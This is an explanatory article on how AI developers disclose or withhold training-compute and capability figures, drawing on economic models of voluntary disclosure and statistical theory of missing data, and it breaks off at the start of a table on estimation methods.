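# Selective Withholding and Privacy-Preserving Reporting of AI Compute and Capability Figures

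## What AI compute and capability figures are, and who has them

Companies that develop large AI models keep compute figures, which measure how much calculation their chips performed, and capability figures, which measure what the resulting models can do. Regulators, forecasters and rival firms want both, but the company usually decides which to publish. Selective withholding means publishing some of these figures and keeping others confidential. Privacy-preserving reporting is a set of techniques and proposals for developers to supply their figures in a form that lets the public see, for example, the industry's total without revealing each firm's number.

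### Compute figures

In a compute figure, "compute" means the amount of calculation that hardware has carried out, though the word can also mean the hardware itself, the chips and data centres. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP is easily confused with FLOP/s, operations per second, which measures a chip's speed. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare FLOP to the distance a car has travelled and FLOP/s to its speed. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The US executive order on AI of October 2023 set its threshold for large models at 10^26 FLOP, more than 300 times as much.

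Anyone who knows what hardware a developer used, and for how long, can work out the figure by multiplying four things: the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed, and their utilisation, meaning the fraction of peak speed that they reach in practice. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, goes through a case in its documentation page *Estimation*. The makers of ImageGPT, an image model of 2020, reported roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100 chip. A chip-day is one chip running for one day, so 250 chips for ten days would do, or 25 chips for a hundred. The V100 has a peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s, a day has 86,400 seconds, and Epoch AI assumed a utilisation of 0.3:

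2,500 chip-days × 86,400 s × 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

Utilisation is the least certain input to the estimate. Large training runs typically reach 30 to 50% of peak because chips spend time waiting for memory and for one another. Using 0.5 instead of 0.3 raises the estimate to 1.35 × 10^22.

The same calculation in reverse gives the number of chips needed for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, a present-day scale. Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of about 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s in the number format most common in training. At 40% utilisation, the run would take about 2.9 million chip-days, or about 29,000 chips running for 100 days.

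A second way to estimate training compute doesn't require guessing utilisation. For ordinary language models, training compute is roughly 6 × the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) × the number of training examples × the number of passes through the data. Epoch AI prefers this method when it has the inputs. The inputs to both methods originate with the developer, and an outsider who lacks them has to guess. For Epoch AI's least certain grade of estimate, the 90% interval runs from about a thirtieth of the stated value to about thirty times it.

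Training compute is the total FLOP used to train one model, under a stated rule for what counts. Pistillo and colleagues found no agreed standard for what to include. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a broad mass of data, and leave out test runs and later refinement. The European Union's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. A compute figure is therefore not very informative without the rule used to calculate it.

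R&D compute is broader still. It includes all the compute a developer uses for research and development, including experiments, failed runs and unreleased models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. For two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6% over one-year periods in 2024 and 2025. These are shares of spending. The final runs' share of actual FLOP is probably somewhat higher, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. Still, a developer could publish an accurate training figure for every model it releases without disclosing most of its R&D compute spending.

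Running a finished model also takes compute, called inference compute. One pass of an input through GPT-3 takes about 3 × 10^11 FLOP, so a trillion passes take as much compute as training the model did. A popular model serves hundreds of millions of people, so over its life its inference compute can exceed its training compute.

### Capability figures

The most common capability figure is a benchmark score, the result a model gets on a fixed set of tasks under a fixed marking rule. Costa (2026) explains in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* that the score depends not only on the model but also on the version of the test, the prompts and tools the testers supplied, the computing budget they allowed for each answer, the judge and the date. The same model can score differently under a different computing budget. A developer who reports "78%" without these details discloses some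 information, but readers cannot safely compare that score with another developer's.

A time horizon measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses tasks that take skilled people a known time and finds the task length at which a model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reported that the best 80% horizon at the time was 1 hour and 10 minutes. Any report of a time horizon needs to include the success rate, because a model's 50% horizon is longer than its 80% horizon, often by a wide margin.

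Dangerous-capability evaluations are narrower and test whether a model could give real help to someone planning a cyberattack or trying to make a biological weapon. The result may be a score or a judgement about whether the model crosses a threshold the developer set beforehand. Costa points out that such results can matter a great deal for policy without tracking benchmark averages, so a published average is a poor substitute for an unpublished dangerous-capability result.

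### What people use them for

Researchers use compute figures to estimate trends. Pistillo and colleagues cite the best-known result, that the compute behind notable and frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. Lawmakers use compute as a threshold because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when capabilities cannot yet be tested. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the US order that set such a threshold, but the AI Act also has one. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that ambiguity in how compute and cost are counted could open loopholes in laws that use them as proxies for capability and risk.

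Forecasters often plot capability against compute to predict when models will reach a given level of skill, and they have to leave out any model for which either figure is missing. Safety decisions draw on a broader mix of figures. A company has to judge whether its human reviewers are keeping pace with the code and experiments that AI systems now produce for it, and whether to move resources into safety research. Chan and colleagues propose metrics for such choices, including how a company divides its compute among its uses.

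### Who holds which figure

No single party outside the developer has the whole picture, though several hold a piece of it. Roughly:

| Holder | Compute figures | Capability figures |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Chips, hours, utilisation and the purpose of each run | All internal results, including those for unreleased models |
| Cloud provider | Chips each customer rents, and for how long; seldom the purpose | Normally none |
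| Chip seller | Chips sold, and to whom; not how hard they run | None |
| Outside evaluator | Normally only the compute its own tests use | Results of its own tests, and its private test questions |
| Regulator | What law or agreement obliges firms to report | The same |
| Public | Papers, company filings, press reports, outside estimates | Scores that developers and evaluators choose to publish |

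Cloud providers and chip sellers could check a developer's account from outside. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) includes among its policy options mandatory reports from both cloud providers and developers, and an international registry of AI chips. But sales records alone can mislead, because the owner of a chip is often not its user. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, SpaceX rents out part of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. Counting by ownership would credit that compute to SpaceX instead of the companies using it.

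Evaluators need access to a developer's system, which the developer wants to protect. They also need to hide their test questions from the developer, who could otherwise train on them. The position paper *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls this the problem of mutual privacy and argues that current arrangements are particularly bad at protecting evaluators' privacy.

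### Public, confidential and undisclosed

Anyone can read a publicly disclosed figure. When disclosure is confidential, the developer gives the figure to a named recipient, such as an auditor or a government office, on terms that limit who else may see it. An undisclosed figure stays inside the company. Chan and colleagues think some of their metrics suit only confidential disclosure, and they recommend that governments build systems for confidential reporting, perhaps ones that produce industry-wide aggregates.

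Real cases do not always fit these categories. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates OpenAI's computing resources from the total electric power capacity that the company disclosed for its data centres. MiniMax and Z.ai revealed their R&D compute spending in documents for investors because they were listing their shares in Hong Kong. In each case, the firm published a figure close to the one outsiders wanted, and researchers used assumptions to estimate the rest. By contrast, a table of released models would omit models that a company uses only internally, so readers would not see that their figures were missing. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, an article from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes the dangers these models may pose as "invisible to the public, policymakers, and third-party auditors".

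In the early 2020s, frontier developers, the firms with the most capable models, went from publishing training details to withholding them. OpenAI published the chip-days used to train ImageGPT in 2020, but Epoch AI had to base its training-compute estimate for GPT-4, released in 2023, on secondhand reporting. By August 2026, Costa could find no training-compute value for any 2026 release in his sample of closed models (those whose developers keep the trained parameters private). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists parameter counts, dataset sizes and training duration among the details that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose for several of their largest systems.

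### Strategic missingness

Some of these gaps exist because the party holding the data gains by withholding it. Strategic missingness is a convenient name for this, though it does not seem to be an established term, and writers in neighbouring fields use their own. Costa describes training compute at the closed frontier as "selectively missing". The closest work in computer science is *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (2020), which starts from the example of American college admissions. Many applicants take both standard entrance tests, the SAT and the ACT, and leave out the worse score if they think it will hurt them. Others send only one score because the date of the second test clashed with something else, and the missing score looks the same on the application form in both cases.

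Compute records have the same difficulty, and more kinds of innocent blank. de Almeida, Klein and D'Ignazio (2024), in *Missing Data*, use "missing data" broadly, for information that goes unrecorded despite public demand for it and also for data that somebody removed on purpose, made hard to reach or seldom updates. For AI figures it pays to keep these apart:

- Nobody recorded the figure. A developer may never have added up the FLOP in thousands of small failed experiments, so it has no total to hide.
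- A contract forbids release. A cloud provider may know a customer's chip-hours and owe that customer confidentiality. The provider is not being strategic, though the customer who asked for the clause may have been.
- The figure is not out yet. A developer may be saving test results for a model's launch. If the launch passes and the results never appear, the explanation wears thin.

It is hard for outsiders to tell why a figure is missing, and a single gap can have two causes at once. A strategic gap does not always hide a remarkable number, because a firm with a fixed rule against publishing compute omits the figure whether it is high or low. Statisticians call data "missing not at random" when the chance of a gap depends on the missing value itself, even after allowing for everything observed. Showing this takes more than evidence that the gap is strategic. *Missing Data as Part of the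 Social Behavior* (Kelman, Manes and colleagues, 2018) hypothesizes that data are missing not at random in a financial trade network, whose members may have known that a self-interested observer was collecting the data and chosen what to reveal.

### Five invented developers

A small example will recur through the sections that follow. Five developers, all invented, use these amounts of compute in one year, where one unit is 10^26 FLOP:

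| Developer | Units of compute |
|---|---|
| A | 40 |
| B | 30 |
| C | 15 |
| D | 10 |
| E | 5 |
| Total | 100 |

Because the total is 100, each developer's units are also its percentage share. Under the H100 assumptions above, A runs about 320,000 chips all year and E about 40,000. Each firm knows its own row of the table and can only guess at the rest. If D and E publish their figures and A, B and C do not, an outsider who adds up the published figures gets 15 units and cannot tell from them that the true total is 100.

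## Why developers withhold figures, and what their silence reveals

In the invented example, D and E publish their figures while A, B and C stay silent. An outsider who wants to know whether the silent firms are large or small has little evidence beyond their choice to stay silent. Economists have studied this kind of inference for more than forty years, mostly in markets where sellers know more about the goods than buyers do. They start from the result that, under a few conditions, a seller gains nothing by withholding information.

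### The unravelling argument

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the result with boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the exact number and may print it on a label, print something vague such as "at least three apples", or print nothing, but may not lie. If there is no label, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have written "at least three" and charged more. If the label reads "at least six apples", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". The seller can foresee these conclusions and so does best to print the true number.

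Economists call this unravelling, because firms disclose in order, starting with those that have the highest figures. Suppose that many firms hold figures spread evenly from 0 to 100, that the audience prefers higher figures, and that at first nobody discloses. The audience values every silent firm at the average, 50. Firms with more than 50 gain by disclosing, which lowers the average among the silent firms to 25. Firms between 25 and 50 then gain by disclosing, the average drops to 12.5, and so on until only a firm with a figure of 0 has no reason to disclose.

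Grossman's proof doesn't need the steps. If a good seller and a bad seller made the same vague statement, buyers would have to offer both the same price. Since buyers don't overpay on average, that price would be less than the good product is worth. But the good seller could have got the full price by disclosing everything, and so would never have made the vague statement. The argument works even for a monopolist, and for buyers who have never dealt with the seller before.

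Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result in a game between a salesman and a buyer. The salesman has several pieces of data about the product and may conceal any of them but can't misreport them. In one possible outcome, the buyer ignores everything the salesman says and the salesman says nothing useful. Milgrom rules this out by requiring the buyer to act sensibly on any report, even an unexpected one. In every remaining outcome, the salesman conceals nothing that matters to the buyer's decision, and the buyer assumes the worst about anything withheld.

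The argument needs all of the following:

- The holder has the figure, and the audience knows it.
- Disclosing costs nothing.
- The audience can check a disclosed figure, so lying doesn't pay.
- Everyone agrees on which direction is good news.
- The audience treats silence as bad news and acts on it.

If training compute met these conditions, every developer except the one with the worst figure would publish. Governments would need only a law against false statements, not one compelling disclosure. The large closed developers don't publish, so at least one condition fails.

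Buyers can count the apples in a box once they have bought it, but nobody outside a developer can count the FLOP it used, and there is no agreed rule for what to include. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which a patient can't verify because "best" has no exact meaning. A developer's claim that a training run is its most efficient yet is similarly hard to verify. Publishing training compute may also do little to influence customers, who can try a model before paying for it and have little reason to pay more because of the figure.

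The other conditions have received more attention from economists, who wanted to know why real companies keep so much to themselves.

### When disclosure has a cost

Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model, which Smith explains in his Stanford course notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, adds a fixed cost of disclosure. This cost can represent the work of producing and verifying a figure or the harm done when competitors read it.

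Take the same even spread from 0 to 100, with high figures welcome and a cost of 20. A firm that discloses a figure of x ends up with x − 20. A firm that stays silent gets whatever the audience thinks silent firms are worth on average. If all firms below some cut-off T are silent, that average is T/2. A firm exactly at the cut-off must do equally well either way:

T − 20 = T/2, so T = 40

Firms with figures above 40 disclose them, and the audience values the rest at 20, their true average. A firm with a figure of 35 accepts being undervalued at 20, because disclosing would leave it with 15.

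In this example the cut-off is twice the cost, so a cost of 10 gives a cut-off of 20 and a cost of 40 gives a cut-off of 80. Once the cost reaches 50, nobody discloses, and the audience falls back on its original guess of 50 for every developer. Disclosure depends on how large the cost is relative to how much the audience cares about the figure. If customers hardly care about training compute, a modest commercial cost could be enough to keep every developer quiet.

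The calculation turns over if high figures are unwelcome, for example because they attract a regulator. A firm at the cut-off now suffers a loss of T + 20 if it discloses. If it stays silent, its loss is the average of the silent firms, which lie between T and 100:

T + 20 = (T + 100)/2, so T = 60

Firms with figures below 60 disclose them, and the figures of firms that stay silent average 80. An observer should guess 80 for a missing figure here and 20 in the other case, even though the cost of disclosure is the same in both.

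Smith also concludes that a firm that doesn't yet know its figure would prefer to commit never to disclose, which may explain blanket secrecy better than the cut-off does. When high figures are welcome and disclosure costs 20, 60% of firms disclose, so the average firm spends 12 on disclosure. But the audience's average valuation is 50 whether or not anyone discloses. A fixed company rule against publishing compute can serve as such a commitment. Once outsiders believe the firm will follow the rule, they can't infer anything about the figure from its silence.

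Critics of the model often object that the cost should depend on what the firm has to disclose. *Voluntary Disclosure when Private Information and Proprietary Costs are Jointly Determined* (Verrecchia, Kim and Taylor, 2020) addresses a version of this objection by letting the cost rise with the firm's information advantage over the market. This assumption seems to fit AI better, because the developer whose figure would most surprise outsiders probably also has the most to lose by publishing it.

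*Discretionary Disclosure* (2001) recounts a later result by Verrecchia that firms disclose more readily when their information is more precise, because withholding precise information hurts them more. Training compute figures are imprecise without an agreed counting rule, so a common definition might lead developers to disclose a few more of them even if nothing else changed.

### When the figure may not exist

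Milgrom assumed that the buyer could verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and acknowledged that this assumption was extreme. He suggested a model in which the buyer can't tell how many pieces of data the salesman has, but didn't pursue it. Ronald Dye's 1985 model, which Smith also works through, is close to that suggestion. In it, there is some probability that a manager has no figure, and a manager without one can't prove it.

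Set that probability at 50%, keep the figures evenly spread from 0 to 100 with high ones welcome, and let disclosure be free. Silent firms now include those with nothing to report, whose true values average 50, and those hiding a figure below the cut-off, whose values average T/2. The firm at the cut-off is again indifferent, so T equals the average over the whole silent group:

T = [0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (T/100) × (T/2)] / [0.5 + 0.5 × (T/100)]

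This simplifies to T² + 200T − 10,000 = 0, which gives a cut-off of about 41. Out of 100 firms, 50 have no figure, about 21 have one and hide it, and 29 disclose. Firms with poor figures can hide them because observers can't tell these firms from the ones that have none. An observer who accused every silent firm of hiding a figure would be wrong about seven times in ten.

The less believable it is that a silent firm has no figure, the fewer firms can hide a low one. If only 10% of firms lack a figure, the cut-off falls to about 24, and roughly two-thirds of the silent firms are withholding one. If every firm has a figure, the original unravelling returns.

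How to interpret a developer's silence depends on whether it is likely to have the figure. Chan and colleagues expect frontier companies to track compute meticulously, because they have to plan pre-training months ahead and reserve hardware for it. A developer therefore very likely knows how much compute its largest training run used, and if it withholds that figure, a cost of disclosure is the likelier explanation. Smith likewise explains silence in other industries by disclosure costs when managers plainly have the information. He reserves Dye's model, in which managers may lack the information, for cases such as clinical trials, whose results arrive at times outsiders can't predict. A breakdown of compute by research activity is closer to a clinical trial. Chan and colleagues consider sorting the uses of compute to be the main obstacle to reporting them, so a firm may not have a breakdown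 to report. It may also have no result for a dangerous-capability test because it never ran the test.

Smith adds that the manager without a figure can also represent a manager who has one but can't credibly convey it, such as a developer bound by a confidentiality clause, or one who doesn't care what the market thinks, which may be true of a well-funded private company.

### Large figures and small figures

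Unlike the high figures discussed so far, a high compute figure is both welcome and unwelcome to the developer, because several audiences read it.

A large figure may impress investors, who see a company with the means to stay at the frontier. It also shows competitors how much they would need to spend to catch up, and it may bring the developer under a law that uses compute as its threshold. Chan and colleagues similarly worry that, under their own proposals, companies could understate how far they have automated their research "for fear of government intervention".

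A small figure is harder to interpret because its meaning depends on how good the resulting model is. If the model is among the best, a small figure suggests an efficiency lead. The developer might like investors to know this, but rivals would also learn that a method using less compute exists and is worth looking for. If the model is mediocre, the figure suggests that the developer can't afford more chips. Two developers with 10 units each could therefore withhold the number for opposite reasons.

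Economists have modelled the conflict between impressing investors and keeping out competitors. Smith summarises a 1990 paper by Darrough and Stoughton in which an established firm wants to report good news to its investors but might draw a new entrant into its market by doing so. If entry is cheap or the entrant is already optimistic, the entrant will probably come anyway, so the firm may as well disclose. The firm benefits from silence when the entrant is hesitating. By this reasoning, secrecy about the scale of computing is less valuable when every competitor is already building as fast as it can. Secrecy about efficiency could still be very valuable, because a competitor that has already decided to build can save money by copying.

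Wagenhofer's model of the same year, also in Smith's notes, allows for any outside party whose response could harm the firm, such as a regulator. In some of its outcomes, firms disclose only moderate figures. Suppose that firms with figures between 20 and 80 disclose and the rest stay silent. The silent firms still average 50, the same as all firms together. But an observer who knows the pattern can rule out any figure between 20 and 80 for a silent firm, so a best guess of 50 would certainly be wrong.

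### How sensitive each figure is

Chan and colleagues give a rough ranking of what developers stand to lose. They propose fourteen metrics for tracking how far AI systems are automating AI research, and they rate how sensitive each one would be for a company to share. Four of them bear on compute and capability:

| Metric | Sensitivity | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How compute is divided among R&D activities and deployment | High | Reveals resources relative to competitors, and research productivity |
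| Compute spending as a share of all R&D spending | Moderate | Reveals the basic structure of spending, but not capabilities or specific techniques |
| Yearly reduction in the compute needed for a given performance | Low to moderate | Leaders may want to advertise it; laggards may not want to reveal their standing |
| Results on tests of AI research skills | Low | Strong performers will publish willingly, though weak results may go missing |

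The ratings are judgements, each with a sentence or two of reasoning, and nobody has measured the commercial harm behind them. Their order still makes sense. The share of a research budget spent on compute hides the size of the firm, since a company that spends 70% could be spending one billion dollars or ten. A yearly percentage improvement hides the starting point. The compute breakdown hides neither, because it gives absolute FLOP for each activity.

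Rating the sensitivity of each metric separately misses what the metrics reveal together. Benchmark scores are rated low in sensitivity and are already public for most important models. A competitor who can combine a model's score with its compute figure can work out how efficiently the developer trains its models, in absolute terms. Compute figures are therefore sensitive partly because the developer has already published capability figures.

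Chan and colleagues expect strong firms to publish the two least sensitive metrics and weak ones to withhold them, reasoning that forms part of unravelling theory. Milgrom analysed a related case in which the buyer can take in only a few of the salesman's many observations. The salesman reports the best few, and the buyer assumes that none of the others is better than the worst one reported. Readers of a benchmark table could well make the same assumption about the results left out.

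### The trade-secret and security case

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware and training compute, among other details, from its 2023 technical report on the model. It gave two reasons that deserve to be taken seriously: the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models.

One reason developers withhold compute figures is commercial, since the figures can help competitors. Suppose a developer used one unit of compute to train a model, then reads that a competitor trained a similarly capable model with a third of a unit. The developer now knows that a threefold saving is possible and roughly how much improvement to look for before settling on its methods. The competitor may have paid for many failed experiments to find that out. A breakdown of compute by activity would reveal more. If it showed that a developer had moved half its compute from pre-training to later stages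 of training, others could guess where it was finding the best returns, and follow. Developers who expect to lose their discoveries this way have less reason to spend money on making them.

Companies in other industries also withhold information, so an AI developer's secrecy is not evidence of anything peculiar to AI. Smith cites studies of firms that redact parts of the contracts they have to file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and of managers on analyst calls who refuse to answer questions about amounts, places and times. The researchers attribute the refusals to an unwillingness to reveal proprietary information.

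One reason developers withhold figures is security. A detailed account of where the chips are and what they are running could help a thief or saboteur choose a target. If developers published the compute behind a dangerous capability, a hostile state would know whether it could afford to develop the same capability. These arguments are strong for training methods, data-centre layouts and the details of weapons-related tests, but weaker for a single yearly total that is rounded and some months old. Such a total reveals nothing about methods, and outsiders can already estimate computing resources from announced power capacity.

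Advocates of disclosure reply that companies are poor judges of what the public should know about them. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) examined more than 7,800 AI-related filings on Form 8-K, which listed US companies use to announce important events. About two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive and avoided negative news. A cut-off model would predict this, but a count of positive filings can't show how many negative ones the companies should have made. They also point to a rise in securities lawsuits over misleading AI claims, from 7 in 2023 to 14 in 2024.

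They propose to handle secrets with the legal test of materiality. A company would have to disclose what a reasonable investor would probably consider important, such as a systematic model failure or the loss of an outside model it depends on. Their precedent is the SEC's 2023 rule on cybersecurity incidents. In their view, companies adapted to it easily and now report incidents faster and in a more comparable form. The precedent weakens the blanket claim that sensitive matters can't go into public reports, since a company can state that an incident happened and what it cost without explaining how to repeat it.

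The disclosure regime that Strauss and colleagues propose would reveal many AI failures but perhaps very few FLOP counts, because they prefer to govern AI by its effects on business and dismiss technical thresholds as arbitrary. SEC reporting also falls mainly on listed companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both private at the time of the proposal. Strauss and colleagues therefore want Congress to reverse the 2012 changes that made it easier for large firms to stay private.

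The two sides are partly arguing about different losses. When a developer loses a trade secret, its competitors gain, and their customers may too, so disclosure that hurts the firm can benefit society, as Smith notes. The developer's loss alone therefore can't settle whether a figure should be public, though publication also weakens the incentive to do research, which counts against it. A security loss has no offsetting benefit, because nobody the public wants to help gains from it. A policy that treats both losses as a matter of "confidentiality" will protect ordinary commercial secrets too much or dangerous ones too little. There are also options between full publication and silence. Chan and colleagues point out, for example, that efficiency figures are less sensitive when aggregated across the industry.

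### Reading a developer's silence

The outsider in the earlier example knows only that D used 10 units and E used 5. Assuming that publishing is equally burdensome for all five developers and that they face the same audience, a single cut-off separates those who publish from those who don't. If large figures are unwelcome, A, B and C must each have used more than 10 units, so the total is above 45. If large figures are welcome, each of the three must have used less than 5, so the total is below 30. The true total is 100, so an outsider who wrongly assumed that large figures were welcome would underestimate it by a factor of more than three, while one who guessed correctly would know only that it was above 45.

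A developer's silence does not by itself show whether the withheld figure is high or low. An observer also needs evidence about motive, such as which laws were in force, whether the company was raising money, and how good its AI models were for their time. Even when the motive is known, models of disclosure give an average for silent firms, not a figure for any one of them.

Readers can infer even less from a developer's silence when the whole industry is silent. According to Chan and colleagues, many frontier companies stopped disclosing pre-training compute in 2024. A general rise in the figure's commercial value would explain this, but so would company rules to withhold the figure whatever it is. In either case, one developer's silence does not distinguish it from the others.

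A developer reveals more by withholding some compute figures than by withholding all of them. If it publishes compute for one model and omits it for the next, it has shown that it can measure the figure and is willing to release it under some conditions. Outsiders can no longer mistake it for a firm with nothing to report, and it evidently has no fixed rule about disclosure. Something about the later model or its circumstances made disclosure less attractive. The omission still doesn't show whether the later figure was embarrassingly low or alarmingly high.

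Companies forecast their own bad news more often than models of voluntary disclosure predict, according to a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma that Smith cites. Managers may want a reputation for candour, or fear a lawsuit if bad news comes out late. An AI developer that expects to deal with the same regulators and customers for years has similar reasons to publish an unflattering figure, so published figures are not necessarily flattering.

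## Finding the gaps in the compute record and estimating what is missing

An outsider can learn little about a withheld figure from one developer's silence. The public record as a whole is more useful because the outsider can compare developers that publish with those that don't, and estimate some of the missing figures from other evidence. The outsider then has to work out how much the remaining gaps could change the total.

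### Three kinds of missing data

Statisticians classify missing data by what makes a value more or less likely to be missing, an approach that dates to a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin. Let Y be a developer's compute, and let X be everything else an outsider can observe about the developer, such as the year and whether its models are closed or open-weight. Let R be 1 if the compute figure is public and 0 if it is missing.

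- Data are missing completely at random if every developer has the same chance of publishing, whatever its X and Y: P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1). This would be true if each developer tossed a coin.
- Data are missing at random if the chance of publishing depends on X but, among developers with the same X, not on Y: P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X). Closed developers might publish less often than open ones, for example, while large and small closed developers publish equally often.
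- Data are missing not at random if the chance still depends on Y among developers with the same X. A developer that withholds its figure because the figure exceeds a legal threshold creates a gap of this kind.

Gaps in the compute record are "missing at random" if an analyst can fill them without bias using figures published by similar developers. The name is confusing because the gaps may still follow a very regular pattern.

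An analyst can test whether data are missing completely at random by comparing the observable traits of the developers that publish and those that don't. If nearly all the silent ones are closed, the gaps didn't fall by chance. But no test on the published data can distinguish "at random" from "not at random". The distribution of compute among all developers with the same X is a mixture:

P(Y | X) = P(Y | X, R = 1) × P(R = 1 | X) + P(Y | X, R = 0) × P(R = 0 | X)

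An outsider can use the public record to estimate three of the four terms on the right. The other term, P(Y | X, R = 0), is the distribution of compute among developers that did not publish a figure, and collecting more published figures doesn't help estimate it.

In the invented example, suppose C, D and E now publish their 15, 10 and 5 units while A and B publish nothing. The public record looks the same whether A and B used 10 units each or 40 and 30. Finding out how much they used would require evidence from outside the record, such as a leak, a data centre's power capacity or a figure that a company later has to file.

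### Which figures are missing

Costa set out to forecast AI milestones from compute and other trends and found that too few models had the figures he needed, so he audited the record instead. He froze the evidence on 12 August 2026 and selected 62 AI systems, either because his planned analysis needed them or because they were important. The selection is not a census, and he lists four systems that he knows it leaves out. For each system he checked whether the public record had a figure for training compute and a time horizon from METR:

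| Systems | Both figures | Compute only | Time horizon only | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 7 | 1 | 19 | 0 | 27 |
| Open-weight | 0 | 35 | 0 | 0 | 35 |

Compute figures are missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems and for none of the 35 open-weight ones. Costa took most of his compute values from Epoch AI's database, which includes outside estimates as well as figures from developers. A blank in his data therefore usually means that neither the developer nor anyone else has published a usable figure.

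The missing compute figures are not missing completely at random. If the 19 blanks had been distributed randomly among the 62 systems, the chance of all of them falling on closed systems would be about one in two billion. Costa's selection of systems may exaggerate the contrast between open and closed systems, though, because he chose them partly for the records they had, and an open-weight model with no compute estimate would have been of little use to him.

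Costa goes further and calls the missingness "unlikely to be ignorable", meaning that analysts who ignore the reasons for the gaps will probably get biased results. He notes that disclosure varies with the developer, the date and whether the model is closed. Those patterns alone would also fit data missing at random, since outsiders can observe all three traits. The counts therefore don't prove his conclusion, though it is plausible given what developers stand to lose by publishing.

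For 2026, it hardly matters in practice whether the compute figures are missing at random, because an analyst would need some closed 2026 models with known compute to estimate the rest, and Costa's sample has none. The analyst would have to use older closed models, which probably took less compute, or open-weight models from developers that may have fewer chips.

Costa's paper is a preprint by a single author, and its percentages describe only the 62 systems he chose. He has released his data and scripts, so others can check his counts. His most damaging finding for forecasters is that only seven systems have both a compute figure and a time horizon. Those seven also come from a short period, so a line fitted through them can't separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms or data.

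Epoch AI, whose database most researchers rely on, has the same trouble with recent closed models. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports "limited data for closed frontier models beyond early 2025" in a note on growth rates. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The largest actual run may be much bigger, because it may be missing from the record. The recorded maximum can be too high only if an estimate is too high.

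Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. One more year of that growth after Grok 4 would bring the largest run to between 2 × 10^27 and 3 × 10^27 FLOP. That range accounts for uncertainty about past growth but not for any change in the growth rate since then, which is what an outsider would most like to know about.

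### Surveys of disclosure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclosed, using 100 indicators, nine of them about compute. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

The fall is not a reliable measure of growing secrecy. Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the indicators for 2025 and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. xAI got only 14 points. In 2024 every company in the index submitted its own report, but in 2025 the researchers had to collect the information themselves for six of the 13.

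Comparing the same companies in both years removes the effect of the newcomers but not that of the new indicators. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. These differences suggest that some companies became much less open while others barely changed.

AI21 Labs is a case that doesn't depend on the scoring. It disclosed training compute of 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 and stopped disclosing its training compute in 2025. It was still one of the three highest scorers, so even a fairly open company may stop publishing this figure. But 6 × 10^23 FLOP is less than a hundredth of one unit in the invented example, so leaving it out would hardly affect an industry total. The number of companies that don't report their compute is a poor guide to how much compute is missing. In the example, the two of five developers that don't report account for 70% of the compute.

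Open-weight developers also leave gaps in the compute record. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) looked for the training hardware of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models. They ran an automated classifier over each model's description page and any code repository or research paper it had. For more than 40% of the models, they found no sign of which chips the developer had used.

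Some of those developers may have disclosed their chips somewhere the classifier didn't look. Ríos and colleagues mention that some Chinese developers name their hardware only in Chinese-language announcements, and their classifier doesn't track certain chipmakers, such as Cerebras. The classifier could also record a hardware disclosure that a developer never made, because it treats a mention of CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, as strong evidence of Nvidia hardware. A developer might mention CUDA only to explain how to run the finished model.

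The result still qualifies Costa's finding that every open-weight system has a compute value. His 35 systems are a selected group, and most models on Hugging Face are far less prominent. Estimating FLOP also requires the number of chips and the training time, not just the type of chip. Ríos and colleagues report that Epoch AI's database of notable models lists training hardware for 38% of closed models, and some of those entries are estimates.

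### Estimating a withheld figure

Outsiders can estimate compute in several ways without the developer's help, and the best method depends on what else the developer or its suppliers have revealed.

| Method | What the outsider needs | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
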